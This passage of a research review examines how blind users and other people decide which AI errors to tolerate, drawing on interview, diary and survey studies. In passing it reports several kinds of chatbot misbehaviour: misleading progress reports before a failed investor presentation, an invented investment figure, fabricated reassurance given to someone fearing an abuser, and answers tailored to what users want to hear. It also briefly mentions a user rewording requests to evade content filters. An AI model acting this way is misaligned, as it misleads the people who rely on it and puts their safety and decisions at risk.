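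People therefore chose their sources by subject. The same woman asked her mother about colours, her father about cars and an artist friend about art. A man who wanted to know an animal's size preferred his sister's explanations to ChatGPT's, because she could compare the animal with a cousin's pet pig or the cat they grew up with. ChatGPT could describe an average cat, but that was less useful to him because he had only ever handled his own.

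Agreement between a person and an AI doesn't prove that a description is right either. One participant recounted an online post about a picture that an AI had described as hands on a braille book. A trained agent from Aira, a paid service that connects blind people with sighted interpreters, agreed. Other people thought the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons. The story is second-hand, but it illustrates a general weakness of second opinions, since the same ambiguous picture can mislead both observers.

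Tang and colleagues argue from such cases that errors and bias are inherent in information access, and that researchers should stop judging descriptions only as correct or incorrect. This is persuasive for matters of opinion, such as the beauty of a garden, the best way to describe a room, or the look of a jacket, where a person can reasonably collect several views. It is less persuasive for questions with one correct answer, such as whether the radiator's power button was lit or what dose a medicine label gives.

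Companies also decide what their tools will describe. Participants reported that AI tools avoided stating a person's race or gender and refused requests about photographs of a shooting. One woman objected that everyone else in her life could see such pictures, so she should be able to have them described. One man had learned to word his requests to get around the filters. Such refusals force users to rely on a person for reasons unrelated to the AI's accuracy.

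Be My Eyes also connects users to sighted volunteers by video, but many participants hesitated to call one, partly because they had already put effort into the AI and would have to start again with a stranger. A woman in late middle age said that people assumed she could not manage things, and described everything when she had asked for one small detail.

Being with other people discouraged the interviewee who would have felt strange asking her phone about a drink, but it does not always discourage people from using AI. Another woman was at dinner with colleagues and friends who were discussing the faces in a painting. She read them Be My AI's description and asked what they thought, which brought her into the conversation. The description gave her something to contribute, whereas the first woman's phone would have replaced help that was already available.

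### Checking and arguing with the tool

*Misfitting With AI* gives the most detailed account of how people check AI output. Its 26 interviews took place in September and October 2023, when all the participants used Seeing AI and only seven used Be My AI. Before the interviews, the researchers asked each participant for examples of output they were confident in, were unsure of, or doubted.

Many participants had learned the limits of their apps by testing the apps on things they already knew. One photographed the shelves of a familiar bar, and Be My AI listed brands that the bar didn't sell. The participant thought the app had recognised one tequila and guessed that another was next to it. Others knew the typical mistakes of text recognition so well that they corrected them without thinking, such as by hearing "dot corn" as "dot com".

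This kind of knowledge helps only when the output looks wrong. One participant had a work document dated 10/01, which Seeing AI reported as a deadline of October 1. The correct date was January 10. Both are valid dates, and nothing in the spoken output showed that the app had interpreted the numbers.

When participants were not familiar with what the AI was describing, they looked for easy ways to check its answers. One asked the driver what colour their shirt was while being picked up for a journey. Another asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, to give to family for emergencies, then dialled it to see whether the phone would ring. The call went through to the school counsellor. For important matters, participants planned ahead and asked sighted people they trusted.

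Users can also check a chatbot's answer by questioning it. An interviewee quoted by Sakib and colleagues liked being able to ask whether a shirt was really red and hear the AI correct itself to maroon. But a correction may only reflect what the user suggested. In *Say It My Way*, Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90. When the user asked whether the label read $69.99, the app gave the right price. The researchers could not tell whether it had analyzed the picture again or just repeated his figure.

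Repeating an answer when questioned is no better a sign of accuracy than changing it. In *Misfitting With AI*, Be My AI called a participant's white cane a hiking pole, and continued to do so after the participant asked whether it was a cane. Questioning is most useful when it produces something the person can judge for themselves, as when Be My AI said it had inferred the guide dog from the cane.

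### Medicine labels and microwave panels

In the interviews published in 2026, blind users of newer tools made the same distinction between trivial and serious tasks. Participants in the study by Dey and colleagues let AI draft emails and prepare presentations, but preferred a person for financial and medical information and for directions they depended on to get around. In *Say It My Way*, participants wanted a sighted person or a second AI tool to confirm medication labels, test dates and medical reports.

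These findings describe a preference, and some of them rest on only a few people. *Say It My Way* cites two of its 11 participants for its statement that users turn to sighted people for medication. The interviewee who told Sakib and colleagues about medicines and soft drinks promised to double-check the medicine but did not say with whom. Many respondents to the larger survey by Garg and colleagues were willing to rely on AI alone for medication labels. The interviews show why some careful users prefer not to rely on AI alone for medicine, but they don't show that most blind users share this preference.

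*Say It My Way* also has some evidence of what people did. After a laboratory session, participants used Be My AI at home for ten days and submitted 363 exchanges, with notes on what they had wanted. Several asked it for advice about medication, and it referred them to professionals. A few accepted wrong readings of microwave control panels and washing-machine knobs, trusting the answer by default because the layouts were complicated and hard to check. Another participant easily caught a mistake about a bag of salad because the app gave an expiry date that she knew was too long ago to be right.

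So people's reliance depended on how hard the answer was to check as well as on the stakes. This fits the expected-cost rule, but it is worrying because people may not take more care when the stakes are higher. As Dey and colleagues point out, people often turn to AI because they have no other source, so they have to spot its errors with nothing to compare its answers with.

Dey and colleagues also warn that trust gained on low-stakes tasks may carry over to high-stakes ones. This can be reasonable, because a user who has checked a hundred tins has learned something about how well the app will read the print on a medicine bottle. But the user may overestimate how accurately the app read the tins, and so trust it too much with the medicine.

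### Blaming the photograph

An app may seem better than it is partly because users often blame themselves for its errors. Sakib and colleagues found that when an app got something unimportant wrong, participants tended to suspect the lighting, the distance or the camera angle. One described this as "garbage in, garbage out". The researchers call this self-blame bias and argue that it shields the model from scrutiny.

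Their study had only six participants, and the researchers did not check the photographs to see whether the users were right. But other studies found the same habit. All 19 people interviewed by Adnin and Das first suspected the picture when Be My AI gave a wrong description, and one of them said that when a chatbot answered poorly, he must have written a bad prompt and it was his fault. A participant in *Misfitting With AI* sometimes wondered whether their own skill at taking pictures was the cause of the inaccuracy.

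The clearest case of misplaced blame involves the photograph of the man with the dog. A participant whom Adnin and Das call Sara tried to explain why Be My AI had put the cane and leash in the wrong hands. Other people had said that Sara's uploaded pictures came out stretched or distorted, so Sara guessed that this one might have been flipped during upload. It had not been flipped, and Sara's camera work could not have caused the error either, because the researchers had supplied the photograph.

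Self-blame undermines calibration because it changes what a person learns from an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user photographs 200 tins, finds ten mistakes and blames eight of them on her own bad pictures. She will conclude that the app misreads about one in 100 good pictures. If bad pictures really caused only four of the mistakes, the true figure is about three in 100. When she later has to decide whether to trust the app's reading of a medicine label, she may photograph the label carefully but expect only a third as many errors as she should.

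She may also choose the wrong remedy. Taking another picture will help if blur caused the error. But if the model tends to generate plausible but false brand names, a sharper picture may produce the same false name, leaving her with two answers that agree.

Users are right that the quality of their photographs matters, as tests by Garg and colleagues showed. A user who blamed the model for every error would also be mistaken, and might give up on an app that could have read the label if she had moved the phone back a little. To rely on the app well, she needs to know how often it fails with good pictures and how often with bad ones, but she usually cannot see whether a picture is good.

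Hong and Kacorri (2024) studied blind people using an object recognition app that returns "Don't know" when its confidence is low. Many of their participants preferred to review the quality of their photographs and identify errors for themselves. A "Don't know" result prevents some wrong answers, but the user can't tell whether the photograph or the model caused the problem.

*Misfitting With AI* argues that developers train these systems mostly on pictures taken by sighted people, so the systems are poorly suited to the ordinary photographs blind people take. On this view, even when a badly framed picture causes an error, the fault lies partly with the company that sold blind people an app designed around sighted photography. A user can accept this argument and stop apologising for her pictures, while still expecting more errors from the blurred ones.

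### Who took part, and when

The studies are small, with six to 26 interviewees each, and their participants are not typical of blind people in general. Most researchers recruited through organisations of or for blind people, their own contacts, or earlier participants. Nearly all participants lived in the United States. The studies also required experience with the tools, and current users are bound to tolerate some errors. The interviews therefore probably missed many people who had deleted an AI app because they found its errors intolerable.

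Agreement between the studies is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. The papers by Sakib and colleagues and by Dey and colleagues come from overlapping teams at one Texas university. Both teams recruited mainly through the same national organisation and asked similar questions. Later researchers had also read the earlier work. Sakib and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues as having demonstrated that acceptance of errors depends on the stakes and the social environment. Tang and colleagues found this in what people told them, but did not test it by varying the stakes or the social environment.

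Self-reports can also be unreliable. People may remember an error they caught and forget the times they didn't check. They may also give favorable answers out of politeness. In the laboratory sessions of *Say It My Way*, one participant who was looking for the exit door rated a description helpful, although she had not found the door from the app's responses alone. The researchers suggest that participants may have wanted to be positive about the technology they were testing.

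The tools have also changed. Adnin and Das interviewed people in early 2024, many of whom were using ChatGPT 3.5, and Tang and colleagues finished their interviews that September. Specific complaints, such as half of Gemini's links being bad, are weak evidence about current models. The general pattern has lasted better, as people separated tolerable from intolerable errors with a navigation aid in 2017 and still did so with chatbots in 2026. But as obvious mistakes become rarer, users will have fewer chances to practise spotting them, and we cannot tell from the interviews whether their everyday uncertainty will persist.

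### Tolerance by choice or for want of anything better

Some of the people who kept using AI tools that made mistakes seem not to have minded the mistakes much. The man sorting his photographs lost nothing when the AI confused two trees. Another of Tang and colleagues' participants called sighted volunteers far less once he had Be My AI, which described things faster and more predictably. He could still call the volunteers, but he chose the AI for most of what he wanted to know. Participants in the study by Adnin and Das valued their independence from sighted help, and one liked being able to ask a chatbot basic questions without feeling silly.

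In other cases, people seem to have settled for a tool because they lacked a good alternative. The man who collected keywords from Gemini did so partly because going through ordinary search results with a screen reader is laborious, since he had to judge whether each item on the page was reliable and interesting. If websites were easier to use, he might not have needed a tool with so many dead links. The people who accepted wrong readings of their microwave panels had no easy way to check them. Dey and colleagues found that some participants used products from companies they distrusted when nothing else was accessible.

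Much of the evidence lies between these extremes. Blind people choose AI over a volunteer, but after years of strangers who describe too much or assume that they can't cope. The choice is genuine, but it might be different if human help were better, so developers should not treat blind users' patience as proof that an app is accurate enough. *Misfitting With AI* asks whether blind people should have to do so much checking.

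Researchers could test how much of this tolerance is preference by making checking easier and seeing whether people do more of it. Aira already lets users pass their conversation with its AI to a human agent, so they don't have to explain everything again. If people who used to accept doubtful descriptions began sending them to an agent, they had probably been putting up with errors because asking was too much trouble.

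## Interviews and diaries from other everyday users

Blind people may accept AI errors partly because they have few easy ways to check for them. Interviews and diaries suggest that sighted people, who can check more easily, also accept errors in some tasks and refuse them in others, often for reasons that have little to do with how accurate the AI is.

### Birdwatchers and voice assistants

In 2022, Kim and colleagues interviewed users of the Merlin bird app, who usually had little at stake. Several said they lost nothing material if the app misidentified a bird, although others worried about learning false information or reporting sightings that would mislead scientists. Most thought the app was right at least nine times out of ten, but they trusted it more when it named a common local species than when they had seen one of the small brown birds that even experts confuse. To check an answer,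 they compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures, looked for the bird the app had identified by sound, or asked other birdwatchers.

Beginners found it harder to spot errors. One said that the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but that they didn't know enough to notice a mistake. Beginners lack the knowledge to check the app's answers, much as a blind user can't see a photograph to check an answer about it.

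None of the interviewees described a time when they had decided not to use Merlin, so Kim and colleagues asked them to imagine higher stakes. In one scenario, a vet needed to know the species of a sick bird to choose a treatment. In the other, contestants on a game show won or lost money by identifying birds with a single source of help. Some interviewees said they would not use the app in these situations. Others said they would, and one thought that trying it on the sick bird couldn't hurt.

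These answers are weaker evidence about stakes than they seem, because the scenarios also changed the task. Some people thought that a bird a vet could not recognise must be hard to identify, or that Merlin's developers had probably not trained it on sick birds, so they expected more errors whatever the consequences. In the game show scenario, some would use Merlin to identify a bird's song but not a picture, and others would use it only if they had to answer quickly.

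In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 failures that 107 users had encountered with assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They sorted the failures into 12 kinds and interviewed 12 people about their experiences. They then asked 268 people to imagine that an assistant they had used had just failed in each of the 12 ways. Participants rated their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the assistant could generally respond accurately. The table gives the average ratings for five kinds of failure, each with an example from the collection.

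| Failure | Example | Confidence in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an ambiguous request | The user asks the age of a fighter called Johnny Walker and hears when the whisky company began | 62.6 |
| Activating when nobody called it | The assistant interrupts a conference call | 57.9 |
| Giving wrong information | The assistant gives a restaurant's closing time as 1 a.m. when it closes at 11.30 p.m. | 44.0 |
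| Not responding when called | The assistant ignores a request for a ten-minute timer | 41.2 |
| Listening for too long | The assistant is still listening when the user gives up and turns off the lights by hand | 38.5 |

This order does not match how much harm each error did. The wrong closing time sent one user on a pointless drive, whereas a user whose assistant listens for too long loses a few moments and has to walk to the light switch. Baughan and colleagues suggest that people resented the wasted effort. They forgave an assistant that activated by mistake because it had not stopped them from doing anything, and they tended to blame themselves for ambiguous requests, much as blind users blamed their photographs. But wrong information did the most damage to a different rating, participants' confidence that the assistant would not harm its users, which a study that measured only confidence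 in its ability would have missed.

Stakes mattered more when people considered what to ask for next. In a preliminary survey of 88 users, people who had just read about a failure still trusted the assistant most to play music, less to text a coworker, and least to send money. The interviewees often stopped using an assistant for the task that had gone wrong but kept using it for others, and later went back to using it for the original task. Simple tasks such as playing music helped to restore their trust. These tasks are an easy way to check whether an assistant is working again, but one that does them correctly may still make mistakes on riskier tasks such as sending money.

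### When users don't know what to expect

Unlike birdwatchers who use Merlin, buyers of a new kind of product may not know what it is for, which makes it harder to decide which errors to accept. In *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025) interviewed nine men who were early adopters of four AI assistants. Two were devices, the pocket-sized Rabbit R1 and the wearable Humane AI Pin. The other two were subscription services, Ohai for managing household calendars and Docus for medical information.

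Joy and colleagues describe three kinds of uncertainty. Functional uncertainty is not knowing what an assistant can do. Advertisements showed the Rabbit R1 ordering taxis and food, but buyers found that it could not. Interactional uncertainty is not knowing how to get the assistant to do something. One owner asked his Rabbit for jokes and stories but often got irrelevant or incoherent replies. Social uncertainty is not knowing what role the assistant should have, such as tool or companion. Another owner talked to his Rabbit on walks as if to a biographer, but it did not carry the conversation over from one walk to the next.

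When a device fails to order a taxi, its owner has to decide whether to rephrase the request or give up because the device can't order taxis. Someone who guesses wrong will either waste time on an impossible task or abandon a useful feature.

The participant who used Docus has bipolar disorder, and the service took some of the strain out of searching for medical information. He put its success rate at "50/50", but liked that it adjusted its list of possible diagnoses as he described more symptoms. He was frustrated when he asked about a drug interaction and the answer was to consult a doctor. He wanted the service to be cautious enough to avoid giving wrong medical information while still answering from his medical history, which Joy and colleagues see as a contradiction.

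His two wishes are more compatible than they seem. A drug interaction is a high-stakes question, so he ought to check the answer with a professional, but Docus has to give him an answer first. It could have told him what doctors generally know about the two drugs and which facts about him it lacked, then advised him to confirm the answer. Joy and colleagues propose a similar message because users may mistake a service's caution for incompetence. How much Docus should say depends on what his 50/50 referred to. If half its answers about drug interactions were wrong, the best it could do was send him to a doctor.

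Participants who got the most from their assistants asked less of them. A nurse with ADHD used his Rabbit mainly as a voice recorder, then had ChatGPT turn the recordings into summaries for patients' records. He said he could now write up 12 patients in an hour. This is contingent trust, since he relied on each product only for what it did well. But the stakes were higher, because a mistake in a patient's record can do more harm than a taxi that never comes.

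### Carrying on after a serious error

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that people often did not use AI less after an error, even one that nearly embarrassed them in front of investors. The study covered 51 chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants, who all used a chatbot daily, recorded short videos about three notable experiences and then talked to the researchers for about two hours at home or at work.

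Many participants felt AI had increased their agency, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. Some finished tasks faster or thought more clearly. Others felt they managed their emotions better, got on better with other people, or could find their way through a complicated system. For example, the parent of an autistic child felt better able to judge the clinicians who offered support.

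People who reported such gains did not use AI much less after errors, even serious ones. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It assured her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because AI had helped her recognise the signs of spiritual abuse and leave a cult, and one failure mattered little by comparison. Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered that it had invented a key figure. He said this had not made him more cautious, because he had never trusted the chatbot.

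Beacock and colleagues conclude that the usual theories of trust may no longer be enough to explain how people use chatbots. They say those theories assume that people adopt a machine only if it is reliable, and that trust grows with each success and shrinks with each failure. Their participants instead weighed their gains in agency against the possible consequences of errors, and judged AI more by what it did for them than by how well it performed.

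This is a good objection to any theory in which reliability alone determines use, but a weaker one to the idea that stakes matter. A salesman in the study said that a risk was worth taking if an error was unlikely and its impact fairly low, which is close to the expected-cost rule. Under that rule, a large benefit can also outweigh a large loss.

Deciding whether to keep a chatbot is also different from deciding whether to use it for a particular task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Rhonda gains 1 unit from each of 500 ordinary uses in a year and loses 50 units in one bad failure. She is 450 units ahead, so she should keep the chatbot. But suppose a finished presentation is worth 20 units, the chatbot fails to produce one in five, and a failure on the eve of a meeting loses her 200. On average, leaving the next presentation to the chatbot would gain her 16 units and lose her 40, a net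 loss of 24. If she asked to see the slides two days early, at a loss of 3 units, a failure would do little harm and she would gain about 13 units on average. She can sensibly keep using the chatbot every day but never again rely on it the night before a meeting.

To contradict a stakes account, researchers would need to find people who kept relying on a chatbot in the same way for the task that had gone wrong. Rhonda was talking about whether to give up the chatbot altogether, so her story is not such a case. Sal's comes closer. He noticed the false figure only after a long exchange, and if he was no more careful with figures afterwards, he was risking money on a source he distrusted. Beacock and colleagues also report that many participants saw no reason to narrow the range of things they used AI for, so some of them may not have distinguished between the chatbot and the task.

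People who believe that their gains outweigh their losses may be mistaken. Rhonda estimated that AI had taken her from 60 per cent of her potential to over 80 per cent, but nobody could check that figure. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of skills people will need later. As in the studies of blind users, the sample included few people who had given up after a serious error. Google, which has its own chatbot, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

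The people with the least settled lives used AI most widely and reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family. She asked a chatbot about her grief, her diet and her problems at work. Nathan, a teacher in Singapore with close friends and many interests, used a chatbot mostly for paperwork and looking things up. AI may have helped Angela more because she had fewer alternatives, but she also had fewer people who might notice bad advice.

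Errors that people only imagine can put them off AI more than errors they have experienced. In a small pilot study, *Error Imaginations*, Knor (2025) held two focus groups with 24 German students. All had used generative AI, but most had never used it for political information. They avoided it for this purpose because they feared it would manipulate them without their noticing. Knor calls this "anticipatory non-use" and notes that people who avoid AI never learn whether their fears are justified. The students differed from Rhonda because they had little to lose by not asking a chatbot about politics when they could read a newspaper, whereas she believed that AI had changed her life.

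### Asking without being judged

One benefit of a chatbot is that the user doesn't have to ask a person. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI answers to electrical engineering questions during the interviews. Some answers were wrong, and in one round the researchers swapped the labels marking which answers came from AI.

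The students considered teaching assistants more credible than AI because the assistants had taught the material and knew where students struggled. But the students avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One student knew that AI made mistakes but could check its answers privately, "so I use it way more than I probably should." Pal and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how knowledgeable a source seems, that reliance depends on social factors, and that the two may operate independently.

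The expected-cost rule offers another explanation if embarrassment counts against asking a person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a teaching assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and a chatbot 80 per cent, and that a right answer gains the student 10 units while a wrong one loses 5. Asking the teaching assistant is then worth 9.25 and asking the chatbot 7, so the teaching assistant is the better choice. If embarrassment takes 3 units off the value of asking the teaching assistant, that value drops to 6.25 and the chatbot becomes the better choice. But if a wrong answer would lose 50 units, perhaps because the question will be in an exam, asking the teaching assistant is worth 4 even after the embarrassment, and asking the chatbot is worth −2.

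On this view, trust still affects reliance, but embarrassment can outweigh it when little is at stake. The same students should then turn to people, whom they trust more, as the stakes rise. If trust and reliance were independent, higher stakes would not have this effect. Pal and colleagues can't tell us which is right, because they did not vary the stakes and relied on what eight students said about their habits. One student also gave a reason unrelated to being judged, which was that AI was her only option when she was stuck at 2 a.m.

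People who seek emotional support discuss more private matters. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 adults who turned to general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, they wrote 92 diary entries soon after their conversations. All gave an interview, and most shared transcripts, 75 in total. Everyone mentioned convenience, and 17 said they felt safer with AI because it would not judge them or pass on what they told it.

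For the people in this study, privacy was part of what they trusted the chatbot to provide, whereas the students in Pal and colleagues' study had treated it as a reason to use a source they trusted less. Someone who confides in a friend about a family quarrel needs both good advice and discretion, and may trust the friend more for advice but a chatbot more for discretion. It is therefore hard to argue that social factors affect reliance but not trust. The chatbot may not deserve to be trusted with secrets, and six participants worried about what its maker might do with their data.

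People could discuss their problems privately with a chatbot without being judged for them, but others might still judge them for using it. Thirteen participants had experienced stigma or conflict over using AI for emotional support, and one thought it would be really embarrassing if other people saw the conversations.

Errors are harder to define in this setting than when an app identifies a bird. Most participants said they controlled the conversation and judged for themselves whether an answer was valid. One called AI's answers a valuable data point to consider alongside other evidence, an attitude close to the everyday uncertainty of Tang and colleagues' blind interviewees. But 17 participants had also learned to shape the answers with prompts and feedback, which increased their trust. One felt misunderstood, rewrote the prompt and then felt "more seen". Rewriting a prompt can make an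 answer more relevant or just more agreeable. Half the participants worried that chatbots told people what they wanted to hear.

The transcripts contain at least one clear, high-stakes error. A participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid that the relative, who knew the participant's address, would come. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in the same situation and that their abusers had not found or harassed any of them. Volpato and colleagues quote this as an example of confident language, but the chatbot also made the claim up, since it had no such cases to draw on. Someone who believed it might stop taking precautions. The stakes are as high as with a medicine label, and the error is harder to catch because the user has no label to recheck.

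### Trust borrowed from institutions

AI appealed to the students and the people seeking support partly because nobody else was involved, but with public services, people found it reassuring to know who was involved. Rannisto and Vainionpää's *Trust-Affording Action* (2025) followed ten Finns from August 2020, using diaries and repeated interviews. The study added five more people in 2022 and finished in 2023. It began with Koronavilkku, the Finnish authorities' contact-tracing app for Covid-19. In the last round, participants were asked to imagine that Kela, the agency that pays social benefits, was using AI.

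Participants tended to judge the organisation using an AI system instead of the software. An animal care worker reasoned that Kela belongs to the government, so any AI it used should be trustworthy in principle. A graphic designer would trust Kela's AI more than a new private company's because she thought public services tested such systems more thoroughly. Rannisto and Vainionpää call this the agent heuristic. They identify three other shortcuts that people used when unsure about a system, based on how urgent the situation was, what other people thought, and how smoothly the system worked. A law student who doubted the Covid app registered after chatting with a neighbour.

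During the pandemic, the danger encouraged people to install the contact-tracing app quickly rather than examine it, because going without it also seemed risky. This suggests that higher stakes don't always make people more careful. An easy setup can also mislead people, since the app may still fail to warn them about an infected contact, and they would probably never know.

Participants often did not weigh anything consciously. Rannisto and Vainionpää use "quiet trust" to mean habitual confidence that people notice only when something seems wrong. One mother noticed that the camera in her child's Pokémon Go game had begun to focus more on their home than on the Pokémon, and she wondered where the pictures were going. After that, the child had to take them against a white wall or let her take them. She still allowed the game but reduced what the family could lose by it, which people can often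 do when they can't make a system more reliable.

Quiet trust is difficult to tell from habit. A person who never thinks about a service may have no expectations of it, and would then be relying on it without trusting it. General questions about trust in AI are also hard to interpret for this reason. Rannisto and Vainionpää cite a 2023 survey by a Finnish government agency in which only 15 per cent of Finns trusted AI services, but most of their own participants at first struggled to think of any AI in their daily lives. People who say they distrust AI may therefore be using it without realising.

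Finns have unusually high trust in their public institutions, so the agent heuristic could have the opposite effect elsewhere. In the Netherlands, where a scandal over childcare benefits made automated decisions a political issue, people might reject an accurate system because of who runs it. The Kela example was also fictional, so it shows only what people thought they would accept. Rannisto worked part-time for a consultancy that helped build Koronavilkku, though not on that project.

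The Finnish findings seem to conflict with those from the students, but the two groups were responding to people in different roles. The students avoided teaching assistants who might think less of them, while the Finns valued an organisation that would be accountable for its mistakes. A university could offer both advantages if it let students ask questions anonymously and had its teaching staff take responsibility for the answers.

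### Reasons, numbers and causes

These interviews and diaries revealed reasons, such as embarrassment, and distinctions people draw, such as between a source's knowledge and its discretion. Like the interviews with blind users, they can't show how common the reasons are. Volpato and colleagues found that 17 of 24 people felt safer with AI, but they recruited only frequent users and excluded anyone taking mental health medication, so we can infer little about the general public. Diaries reduce memory errors, but people still choose what to record. Beacock and colleagues asked participants for experiences they found interesting or noteworthy, which leaves out routine successes.

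People can also be wrong about why they do things. A student may say that she uses AI to avoid being judged when she mostly likes getting an answer in seconds. Chatbots are private, fast and always available, so interviews can't easily show which of these matters most. A researcher could test this by letting some students send questions to a teaching assistant anonymously, while keeping the wait for a reply the same. If those students asked more questions than before, fear of judgement had been holding them back, but if they stayed with the chatbot, speed was probably the better explanation.

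## Surveys of how much accuracy people demand

Surveys can show how common the habits described in interviews are. But asking people how important accuracy is, or how much they trust a tool, does not directly measure how many errors they would accept.

### Work and personal life

For *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), Besanson and Todeschini surveyed 300 members of an online panel in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in September 2024. They asked how important it was that people's AI tools gave accurate information or outputs, once about tools for work and once about tools for personal life. Of the 300 respondents, 170 answered both questions.

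| How important accuracy is | At work | In personal life |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely important | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| Very or extremely important | 67.0% | 32.9% |
| At least moderately important | 95.3% | 71.2% |

The same people answered both questions, so the gap does not come from differences between groups. Twenty-nine of them called accuracy extremely important at work but not in personal life, and only three did the reverse.

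Yet 34.1 per cent expected a significant impact on their personal lives if the tools became unavailable, compared with 15.3 per cent who expected one at work. People can depend heavily on a tool without demanding much accuracy from it. For example, a driver who relies on a navigation app may tolerate an occasional route down a closed road. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that the figure for work is lower because workplaces often have fallback procedures or human oversight. But their question about work mentioned only "AI-powered tools", while the one about personal life gave navigation and productivity apps as examples. Many people would miss their navigation apps but don't think of them as AI, so the wording could account for some of the gap.

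A larger problem is that the survey asked how important accuracy is, which doesn't show how many errors people would accept. An accountant might call accuracy extremely important and still use a tool that gets one figure in ten wrong, because she checks every figure. Someone who considers accuracy only moderately important in a music app might delete the app after three bad playlists. The survey also did not define accuracy, so some respondents may have taken it to mean no errors at all, and others to mean answers good enough to use.

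Work and personal life are also crude measures of stakes. Work includes both surgery and emails about the office party, and the woman in the earlier example would have to count both her tins and her medicine as personal life. People may also be stricter at work because a manager or client will see the mistake, even when little else depends on it. The survey can't separate this effect from that of higher stakes.

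The paper also has some internal inconsistencies. Its abstract gives a z-score (a measure of how far a difference exceeds what chance would usually produce) of 6.29 for the gap between 24.1 and 8.8 per cent. The body gives 3.80 for that gap and 6.29 for the wider gap between 67.0 and 32.9 per cent. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap, so the error does not change the conclusion.

The figures for missing answers are more worrying. According to the paper, 14.0 per cent of respondents have no answer about work and 14.3 per cent have none about personal life. Even if these were all different people, 215 of the 300 respondents should have answered both questions, but the analysis includes only 170. If the other 130 were mostly people who seldom use AI at work, for example, the percentages may not hold for the whole sample.

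The abstract also links stricter standards at work to heavy app use and experience, but neither has a significant effect in the paper's statistical model. In that model, people who relied more on AI at work were less likely to hold it to a stricter standard there than in their personal lives. Besanson and Todeschini suggest that these people may have grown comfortable with occasional errors. It is also possible that people who can't accept errors at work avoid relying on AI.

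### The same percentage in different uses

In 2015, Kay, Patel and Kientz introduced a more direct method in *How Good is 85%?*, asking people to judge specific error records. Engineers had built a sensor that could correctly identify, 85 to 90 per cent of the time, which household appliance was running, but nobody knew whether users would find that good enough.

Participants read a description of an imaginary device, then rated how acceptable they found its accuracy in each of 16 track records, which had different mixtures of missed events and false reports. In one record for an electricity monitor, the participant had used a clothes dryer ten times in three months. The monitor correctly reported eight of those uses, mistook the dryer for something else twice, and twice reported the dryer when another appliance was running.

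Two of the devices were burglar alarms that differed only in what they did on detecting a stranger. One sent the owner a text message and the other called the police. An alarm's recall is the share of intruders it detects, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are genuine. Kay and colleagues found that acceptability tracked a weighted average of the two:

score = precision^α × recall^(1 − α)

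The weight α runs from 0, when people care only about recall, to 1, when they care only about precision. Among the 24 people assigned to judge both alarms, α was about 0.42 for the one that sent texts and 0.53 for the one that called the police.

For example, suppose ten strangers break in. Alarm A detects all ten but gives ten false alerts. Alarm B gives no false alerts but misses five strangers.

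| Alarm | Recall | Precision | Score if it texts the owner | Score if it calls the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Engineers often combine precision and recall into a single number called the F1 score, which is 0.67 for both alarms. But given these weights, people would prefer alarm A if it sent texts and alarm B if it called the police. After a false text, the owner only has to glance at the phone, but a false call brings police to the door for nothing. With so few participants, the weights are uncertain, and the true weight for the police alarm could be slightly below 0.5. The evidence that people gave more weight to precision when the alarm called the police is stronger than the evidence that their preference between the alarms would reverse.

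The expected-cost rule described earlier used one loss, L, for any wrong output. For the alarms, it needs two, one for a missed intruder and one for a false alert. An overall percentage doesn't show how many of each error there are, so 85 per cent accuracy can satisfy people in one use and fail in another. Kay and colleagues give the example of a sensor that identifies appliances. A few false reports will hardly affect a household's search for the appliance that uses the most electricity, but they could start an argument if parents use the same sensor to enforce a limit on television.

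Li and colleagues found that people make a similar distinction with chatbots. In August 2025 they gave each participant one of 24 scenarios, two of which involved the same kind of reasoning failure. In one, the chatbot failed to mention Kenya when someone writing a trivia quiz asked for African countries beginning with K. In the other, it suggested a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. Participants given the quiz scenario mostly worried about spreading a false belief or losing confidence in the tool, while those given the recipe scenario worried about injury.

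Half the participants learned what the person wanted from the chatbot but not what went wrong, and they tended to name the same risks as the others. They seem to have judged the danger from the task rather than the particular error. One had asked AI for recipes before but "would not ask AI for one in this scenario", because it could be a matter of life and death.

Participants also tended to rate physical harms as less likely than other kinds. They may be right, since physical harms are the rarest kind in public reports of AI incidents. But a cook who knows that an allergic reaction could kill a guest may still not check a chatbot's recipe for nuts if they think the chatbot is very unlikely to include them.

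People may also be poor judges of their own tolerance for errors. In a second study, Kay and colleagues asked 22 people to rate the rain forecasts of weather apps they already used, then to rate imaginary records for one of those apps. Using data on the real forecasts' accuracy, the researchers found that people rated real forecasts more favourably than equally accurate imaginary ones. Differences in accuracy also affected ratings of the real forecasts less. Surveys about hypothetical systems may therefore make people seem stricter than they are. Some of the leniency could simply be because anyone who couldn't stand an app's forecasts had probably switched to another. A wrong rain forecast also matters little, so the result may not extend to medicines.

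### Trust by task

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran the study with the accounting firm KPMG, which helped fund it. The fieldwork took place between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), so the answers predate many current tools.

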